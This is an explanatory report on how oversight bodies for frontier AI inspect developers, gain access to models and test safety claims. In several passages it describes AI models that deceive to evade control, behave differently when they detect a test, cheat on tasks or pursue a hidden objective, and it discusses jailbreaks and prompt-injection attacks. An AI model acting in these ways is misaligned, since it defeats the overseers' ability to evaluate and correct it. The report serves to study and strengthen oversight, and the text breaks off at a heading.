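# Expertise, independence, authority and timing in the oversight of frontier AI

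## What oversight bodies for frontier AI do and what they need

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A small number of companies, called developers here, train these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer without anyone watching each step. An oversight body is any public or private institution that checks developers from outside.

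Writers have defined "frontier" AI in two ways. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as highly capable general models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. Toner and Fist, who drew on workshops with both supporters and sceptics of regulation, preferred to define it as whatever is at the leading edge. The choice affects how much work an oversight body has. A definition based on danger keeps old models under oversight as new ones are added, whereas one based on the leading edge drops a dangerous model once better ones arrive.

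Lawmakers need a measurable criterion, so they often fall back on the amount of computation used in training. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for instance, relies partly on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Toner and Fist warned that developers would learn to adjust their accounting to stay below any such threshold, much as people split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

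Oversight consists of three tasks. Inspecting means finding out what a system can do and how its developer handles it. Challenging means looking hard for evidence that the developer's own account is wrong, such as a claim that safeguards keep weapons advice from users. Intervening means changing what happens next by requiring a safeguard, delaying a release or withdrawing a model already in use.

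How much of this governments should take on is disputed. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed licensing, but acknowledged that heavy rules could hold back innovation. Toner and Fist were more cautious, arguing that agencies lacked the capacity for demanding rules, that good practice was still immature, and that a large burden would push developers to design around the law. They thought government should start by improving its visibility into frontier AI. Both documents had ties to the industry. Anderljung and colleagues' white paper had co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Toner was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion about such ties "healthy" in *Frontier AI Regulation*, their short summary of the white paper.

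### The main bodies in December 2026

The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, which the AI Office enforces with the rest of the European Commission and national authorities. Britain has no comprehensive AI statute and leaves most matters to existing regulators. Its AI Security Institute researches and tests advanced models. The American federal body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and works through voluntary agreements with developers.

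American states have gone further than the federal government in writing binding rules. New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and a similar Illinois statute all require large developers to publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

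| Body | Legal status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; helps enforce a binding statute, the AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government evaluation institute with no statutory power to compel or punish developers |
| US CAISSI | Centre within NIST, in the Commerce Department; tests models by voluntary agreement |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the first receives incident reports and the second can seek civil penalties |
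| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services, with the Attorney General | Statutory powers under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: state authorities under SB 315 | Statute takes effect at the start of 2027; audit duty begins in 2028 |

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April. Its engineers begin using it on 1 May. A few outside partners get access on 1 September, and the public gets access some weeks later.

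In January nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, the developer included. Capabilities can appear or improve suddenly as models grow, and people often discover more of them afterwards by giving a model new tools or further training. An oversight body can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can learn that the training run is under way. Toner and Fist suggested a register in which developers would report:

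- the computation a model requires
- key facts about its training data and design
- its test results
- the developer's security and risk management practices

To get reliable information, an oversight body needs developers who are legally required to report to it or have promised to. It also needs staff who understand the developers' answers well enough to notice when one looks odd.

From May the model is in internal deployment, meaning that the company uses it but customers cannot. It may be writing much of the company's code, including code for its successor. Some of the risks are already present. Someone could steal the model's weights (the files of numbers that make it up), and a model with access to company systems could do damage there. Outsiders can also learn the least about the model at this stage, because they cannot put questions to it as anyone with an account can after release.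 An oversight body sees only what the developer shows it or what the law entitles it to see, and it must first know that the model exists.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how American federal officials get early access to models under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners". For the imagined model, those 30 days would probably begin in early August, three months after the company's engineers started using it.

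The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. If a model's main danger were its knowledge of pathogens, officials would have to identify it another way, such as through CAISSI's voluntary testing, which also covers biological and chemical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that one official both sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

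Someone then has to decide what to do about the testers' findings. Anderljung and colleagues described options ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and expected many cases to fall in between, with release under added safeguards. At this point an oversight body needs evidence that can withstand the developer's objections and a way to enforce its conclusion when a launch date is close and the company disagrees.

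Oversight has to continue after release because users find ways around safeguards and new tools can make an old model more capable. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant information came to light. The 2026 agreements between the American centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for assessment before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

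A body's remaining options by then depend heavily on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it or switch it off, but once it publishes the weights, other people have copies on their own machines. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, but no American agency could have recalled the copies, whatever the assessors found.

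### Four requirements, and why they don't add up

Overseeing the imagined model requires four things at different moments. Technical expertise is the ability to work out what a system can do and to judge the developer's evidence about it. Independence is the freedom to reach and report conclusions that the company or the government of the day would not welcome. Authority is the power to obtain information and require changes. It is statutory when it comes from law and doesn't depend on the company's consent. Timing is the ability to do all this early enough to make a difference. It can be expressed as a response lag, the time from the first sign of a problem to an intervention that takes effect.

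An oversight body needs expertise, independence, authority and good timing together, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Expert testers who discover that a model can help build a weapon can only issue a warning if they have no power to stop its release. A regulator with sweeping powers but nobody able to run the tests doesn't know when to use them. Without independence, the finding and the power to act on it may both exist, but somebody with an interest in the outcome prevents that power from being used. An order to withhold a model does nothing if it comes a week after the weights went online.

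Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model is on its way and each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding. Multiplying these gives the body about a 41% chance of preventing the harm. If the figure for authority is only 10%, the overall chance falls to about 5%. Making the testers infallible would raise that only to about 6%, whereas raising authority to 30% would raise it to about 15%. These estimates are probably too high because they assume that the links fail independently, when a body with little authority will usually also get poorer information and so detect less. New funding or legislation is therefore best directed at the weakest link, which may well differ between London, Brussels and Washington.

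The chain is too simple in at least three ways. First, publicity can sometimes replace authority. A company may change course because an embarrassing finding frightens its customers or investors, or because it wants to avoid a harsher law. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies partly on this idea. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but prescribes no fines for private companies.

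It is much less clear how far this would work on a frontier developer with a great deal of money at stake in a release. American car safety is an encouraging but ambiguous precedent, because the government there both publishes its crash tests and sets national safety standards, so the gains can't all be credited to publicity. Publicity also requires somebody to publish, and ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had reported in September that the White House was withholding the voluntary testing framework it finalised the month before. CAISSI still issues guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to somebody attempting a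 task. But general advice on how to test doesn't put pressure on any particular company.

Oversight also doesn't have to run through a single institution. An evaluation institute can pass its findings to a regulator that has the power to act on them. Courts may supply some of the authority an evaluation institute lacks by making developers pay for harm. But Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether liability could ever replace regulation, and lawsuits generally come after the damage.

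The links can also change over time. Toner and Fist hoped that a modest office running a register of models would be a "seed crystal" around which government could build more capacity. If they were right, a body that looks useless by the arithmetic above could still be worth founding, provided it has time to grow before anyone badly needs it.

### Grading independence and authority

Statutory words like "independent" and "empowered" are hard to compare across countries. Prabhakar and colleagues try to make them measurable. Their framework, current to August 2026, grades a country's whole portfolio of official AI policy on 25 criteria. Evaluators break these into narrower questions, score each from 1 to 5 and cite the provision behind every score. One question covers both the independence and the authority of an oversight body. Its scale is condensed below, with independence and authority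 shown separately.

| Score | Independence | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None specified | None specific to AI |
| 2 | Vague statements about impartiality | Vague statements of need, no defined powers |
| 3 | Some measures, such as a reporting structure | Limited or unclear for key actions such as investigation |
| 4 | Clear provisions for significant independence | Defined powers to investigate, fine or set standards |
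| 5 | Strong guarantees in statute or structure | Own rule-making, broad investigation, direct enforcement |

NIST's description of CAISI mentions voluntary agreements but no power to compel anyone, so on that basis CAISI would score 1 or perhaps 2. Prabhakar and colleagues allow a formal score of 1 only after a documented search finds nothing. If the search is inconclusive, the evaluator must mark the item "not scorable".

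The EU AI Office is harder to place. It helps to enforce binding law, which suggests a 4 or a 5, but it sits inside the Commission, the EU's political executive. Evaluators must choose the highest level whose description fits as a whole, so weak independence could lower the office's score to a 3, which would understate its powers. Scoring powers and independence separately would fix this, and would follow the paper's stated practice of dividing items that combined features which can differ in practice.

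Other questions in the framework roughly correspond to the remaining requirements. One covers a body's resources and expertise, with top marks for protected long-term funding and a plan to recruit and keep specialists. Others cover compliance monitoring, penalties and the legal force of the rules. In a worked example on legal force, the EU and South Korean AI statutes would each score 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would score 2.

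The framework covers timing least well. It gives credit for a defined process of reviewing and updating policy, which is slower than moving from a warning to an order. The new state laws make at least the first step easier to measure by setting deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident. According to The Paypers, the deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

All these grades describe written policy. Prabhakar and colleagues say that a well-drafted law can score highly even if officials barely enforce it, and that an effective institution with few published rules can score too low. They have not yet had several independent evaluators apply the full framework to complete national portfolios.

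The overall score is a weighted average, so strengths can offset weaknesses. Under the default weights, the question on independence and authority counts for one part in 120. A country could move its oversight body from the bottom of that scale to the top and raise its total by only about 0.03 of a point. Partly for this reason, the paper advises readers to start with the separate results. Anyone asking whether a body could stop a dangerous release should look first at the lowest of them.

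## Access to models, documents and staff

Developers hold nearly all the evidence an oversight body needs. This evidence includes a model's replies, its training records and logs of its recent activity inside the company. Overseers need each kind to answer different questions.

### What each level of access reveals

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, but has only black-box access, which means sending requests and reading the replies. Working instructions would show that the model could help, but a refusal is only weak evidence that it couldn't. The model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, a separate filter may have blocked the reply, or the inspector may have worded the request badly. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

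Testing a version of the model with the safeguards removed shows an inspector what the model can do. If it answers requests that the public version refuses, the inspector knows that only the safeguards prevent those answers, and can measure how much effort it takes to get around them. Without such a version, the inspector may be unable to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with strong safeguards. The difference matters because anyone who stole the dangerous model's weights could remove its safeguards.

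Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The raw reasoning traces may show that the model identified the task as a test, or that it got a good result by cheating. An inspector who sees only the final answer could miss both. The traces are imperfect evidence, since they can leave out what actually led to the answer.

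White-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal workings, lets inspectors run experiments they can't run by questioning the model alone. They can train the model further on biology papers and measure how much more capable it becomes. They can also use its internal calculations to search automatically for prompts that defeat its safeguards, or look for internal signals that accompany deception. Without this access, inspectors may underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

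Some facts are very hard to recover from the finished model. Training records can show that test questions were in the training data, which would make the scores unreliable. They can also show that the developer trained the model to keep objectionable thoughts out of its reasoning traces, which would make clean traces much less reassuring. Tests only approximate the real work and permissions a model has in internal deployment, but logs of that deployment show what the model did, including in unplanned incidents.

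Interviews with staff help an inspector make sense of a company's models and documents. An engineer can explain why the company abandoned a test, or mention a document that the inspector didn't know to ask for. METR (2025), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. Staff may be guarded in a meeting that their employer has arranged, so a confidential channel is also useful. The EU's AI Office has opened one for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

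Even complete access to a developer would leave gaps in the evidence about real-world use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this evidence comes from the organisations that deploy a system, and that often nobody collects it. They cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside contractor for data about its algorithm and failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely information.

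### The case against black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors with white-box access could mount stronger attacks, interpret a model's behaviour better and test the effects of further training. They also wanted auditors to see material such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. They based their argument mainly on research techniques, because few outsiders had yet had such access to a frontier model.

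Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested part of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped, and the comparison doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

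METR's reviews show what access to documents and staff can add. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research. With the help of non-public material, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. Outside testers with deep access have also found gaps in a developer's internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*.

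### Access by right and by consent

Of the governments discussed here, the EU has the clearest legal right to inspect developers. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The AI Act sets out a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps.

1. The developer notifies the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office therefore shouldn't have to learn of the model from a press release.
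2. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue before it makes a formal demand. According to the European Commission, the office had already spent a year receiving information and holding technical discussions with developers before its enforcement powers began.
3. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the act obliges developers to keep, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.
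4. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

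The act (European Union, 2024) also allows independent experts to carry out evaluations on the office's behalf. Breaching either article can lead to a fine.

This sequence protects developers from searches made without specific grounds. To check compliance, the office must request documents before it can evaluate the model. If it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model without that step. The articles cover the other levels of access less fully. Internal logs could count as further information under Article 91, but neither article mentions interviewing staff or visiting premises.

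The Commission first used these powers to send written questions, which Mätzler dates to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman quoted by Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, published on 1 September 2026, appears to concern the same requests.

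The questions covered security, safety and copyright, and Mätzler reports further questions for models with systemic risk. Nemko, a compliance company, lists questions about protection against model theft, the access developers give to outside evaluators, and what they do with those evaluators' advice. The Commission can thus use its legal powers to check how well voluntary inspection is working. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not identify the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). A request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

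Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access, so it can test models before release only when developers let it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits this testing with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, so voluntary access can achieve a good deal. But in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The institute had no legal claim to access during that time, and it would take legislation to create one.

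Federal access in the United States also depends on developers' consent, including the early testing period of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order contains no public definition of the "covered frontier models" that officials may ask to see. Publishing the classified cyber benchmark would help developers train for it and might give attackers ideas. The Federation describes early access only to models, so officials would need some other agreement to obtain training records, internal logs and interviews.

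### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders' deepest access to a frontier developer in late 2026 came from private agreements. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would, among other things, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

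Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

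OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and may request that an assessor delay publication. The agreed scope could matter more than either of those rights, because assessors can't report on subjects they didn't get to examine, even if they may publish everything they find.

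Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges is right about the legal position, but expelling METR after such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, so the access has some protection. That protection is weaker against smaller changes that the public might never hear about, such as slower replies to requests or a refusal to share one set of logs.

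Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. Under their alternative, before testing begins, the evaluator would write down the question, the evidence needed to answer it and how long access should last, and a supervising body would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision.

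They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result of an evaluation. This rule is sensible because a developer has a reason to withhold documents if doing so can produce a clean report. Withholding a document is much less attractive when the report lists it as a question the evaluator couldn't answer.

The plan also addresses part of the case for lighter oversight. Broad access takes up engineers' time and exposes secrets irrelevant to the question. An inspector checking whether a model can write malware may need a version without safeguards and a good set of tests, but probably not the company's hiring figures.

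### Internal use and AI-run research

Hiring figures are relevant to judging how much of a developer's research its own models are doing. A model that helps build its successor can speed up progress inside the company before customers see anything new. It may also take many actions that no employee reviews, so logs become the main record of what it did.

Outsiders have begun to inspect this kind of use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents working inside developers would act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part voluntarily, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces.

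METR then spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

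Someone outside the company could have charted the scores of released models. Working out how much AI, extra staff and extra computation each contributed required internal records, and the answer remained very uncertain even with them. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

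The same visit let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The company's public risk report of August 2026 said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public wording was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

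Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Regular disclosure would give officials figures to compare across companies and over time, which a single visit can't provide. Anthropic's August report suggests that officials would need the underlying estimates as well as a summary, since its summary left out the most informative part.

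### Trade secrets, stolen weights and spies

Developers have three serious reasons for keeping outsiders away: competitors could learn their methods, thieves could get the model weights, and an inspector could be working for a foreign government. The usual remedies are secure rooms, security clearances and work on the company's premises, which address some of these dangers much better than others.

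Trade secrets are the hardest to handle because they affect publication as well as access. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. It has a commercial interest in preventing that, but people worried about the speed of AI development might also want the details kept secret.

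METR's staff had seen the evidence, but its readers couldn't. The "data vaults" that Kalkar and colleagues describe wouldn't have helped, because they restrict copying and retention, which can stop an inspector from leaking evidence but doesn't let readers see it. METR's partial solution was to reserve the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could then see where they were relying on METR's word.

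Kalkar and colleagues would go further by tailoring the report to each reader. The company and the supervising body would receive the full report, a regulator or court would see it where corrective action was needed, and the public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. This looks like the best answer to the trade-secret objection, because a body outside the company with the power to act would see the evidence. It works only where such a body exists and can keep the evidence confidential.

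The danger to the weights is easier to reduce. An evaluator who takes a copy of the weights creates another place to steal them from, and attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information. Inspectors can avoid making copies by working on the developer's machines, where they can still run white-box experiments. But the developer may be able to see which tests they run and so learn what they suspect. Agreements for on-site work should therefore limit what the developer may monitor, except where it needs to protect its systems.

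Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators and their staff to guard against spies, with loss of certification and legal penalties for anyone who mishandles information. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models alongside the American agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on developers for money. But security clearances shrink the pool of people who can do the work, and are a particular problem when the inspector comes from another country.

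Hungary's proposal to place EU teams inside developers would face that problem. Such teams could give a public authority something like the daily presence that METR has at Anthropic, and could notice things that a written request would not reveal. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention a permanent presence, so the EU would probably need new legislation or the developers' agreement. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so European officials would work beside technology that another government considers sensitive. After the White House's intervention over British testing, the EU could not count on the US government's consent.

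## How an oversight body tests a developer's safety claims

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting its test results and safeguards. Much of an overseer's work is checking claims like "this model does not meaningfully help an attacker". Nobody can test that claim as worded, because it leaves open who the attacker is, what counts as help and how hard the developer looked for it.

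### Which attacker, and compared with what

An overseer begins with the threat model: who the attacker is, what they want to do and which steps they couldn't manage alone. Whether a safety claim holds can depend on the attacker. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A claim that the model can't provide the help an attacker lacks would therefore be false for the amateur and probably true for a group trying to invent a weapon. A reader told only that the model stayed below the threshold for new weapons may not realise that it had crossed the lower threshold for known ones.

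"Help", or uplift, also needs a baseline. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who can get the book from a library. If the baseline includes older models, a developer can truthfully report a small increase with every release while the total uplift grows large.

### Choosing the test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse, each with its own assumptions about the attacker. Automated tests are broad and easy to repeat, but they miss the back-and-forth of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model, which reveals more about skilled attackers than about beginners. To test a claim about amateurs, an oversight body needs the third method, an uplift trial, in which researchers compare what one group achieves with the model and what another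 achieves without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little lab experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet. The others also had the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Leading models had by then outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so anyone relying on those scores alone would have overestimated how much the models helped beginners in the laboratory.

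The trial also did not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if ten people with AI had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though no improvement was still plausible. Untrained readers often take "no significant difference" to mean that there was no difference, when it means that the trial did not detect one.

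The trial is also old evidence for a claim about a current model. By August 2026, Anthropic had written in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Cheaper studies can keep up with new models more easily. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 57 novices work through computer-based benchmarks, which can't show whether they could carry out the steps by hand. Whatever the study design, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. A developer that publishes only the model's score leaves out the comparison between people with and without the model, on which its claim depends.

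### Drawing out what the model can do

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim applies only to one test set-up if it doesn't describe how the testers elicited the capability. It cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation method affected results on some tasks far more than using a newer model version did. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 63% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 99% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

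Overseers should compare the testers' effort with the effort a real attacker would make. Developers don't always make this comparison easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point because it listed elicitation methods without linking them to what attackers might do.

A less obvious problem is how to count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48.4% on a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio, which tested the same model, excludes refusals from its calculations, which would give a score of about 57%. All three figures exceed OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, so the choice of method made no difference here. But a model with a raw score of 30% and the same number of refusals would exceed the threshold under OpenAI's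 method and fall below it under the other two.

OpenAI's adjustment is cautious because it assumes the model could have answered whatever it refused. But it also makes models harder to compare, since a model can appear more capable by refusing more often. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that this may explain some of Astra's larger gains. Testing a version without safeguards avoids most of the problem. OpenAI did this for its most demanding biology tests. The unrestricted version scored 0.35 on one test and 0.45 on another, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the ordinary version, so refusals were probably not hiding much capability.

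### Trying to break the safeguards

The best models have made it harder for developers to claim that a model can't help attackers. OpenAI accepts that Astra has reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. The claim then becomes that safeguards stop attackers from using that capability, which needs a different test.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so success rates per attempt are easy to misread. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in third-party content such as web pages. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a one in five chance of getting through at least once, and an attacker with 1,000 tries would have nearly a nine in ten chance. OpenAI accounts for this in another test by giving the attacker a set number of attempts and crediting the model only if it resists all of them.

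The overseer must also know which protections were active during testing. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which check whether prompts can get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, without the additional filters that protect the public product, so the results probably understate how well the whole product is protected.

Britain's AI Security Institute measures the effort an attack takes. According to Computer Weekly, the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak" rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. That is progress, but several hours is not long for a determined group, and one person can pass a working method to many others. The government acknowledged in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried.

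### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester makes 100 dangerous requests and the protected model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.03. A model that fails 3% of the time would therefore pass the test about once in every 20 attempts, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The idea is an old one in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal warning in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't prove there is no risk.

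If a system completes 100 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero, but the trials can't rule out a rate of 3 in 100, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at a million uses a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
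| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate at ε as log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, that is 29,956 trials. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the tester wrote ten versions of each of ten requests, and the model responded the same way to every version of a request, there would be only ten independent results. The upper bound would then be about 26%.

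These estimates also assume that the trials are representative of real use. Attackers undermine that assumption because they look for a request that works and then repeat it. The bound also applies only to the kind of use that was tested. If all 100 trials were attacks, and only 100 of the million daily uses are attacks, a 3% bound allows about three successful attacks a day, rather than 30,000 failures. Officials should therefore ask which uses a reported failure rate covers.

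Tasks with several stages are harder still. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test that divides a dangerous task into four milestones and gives an AI agent ten tries at each, all of which fail. It calculates how many tries the agent could have in the real world before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 in 100, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

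### How careful testers still get misled

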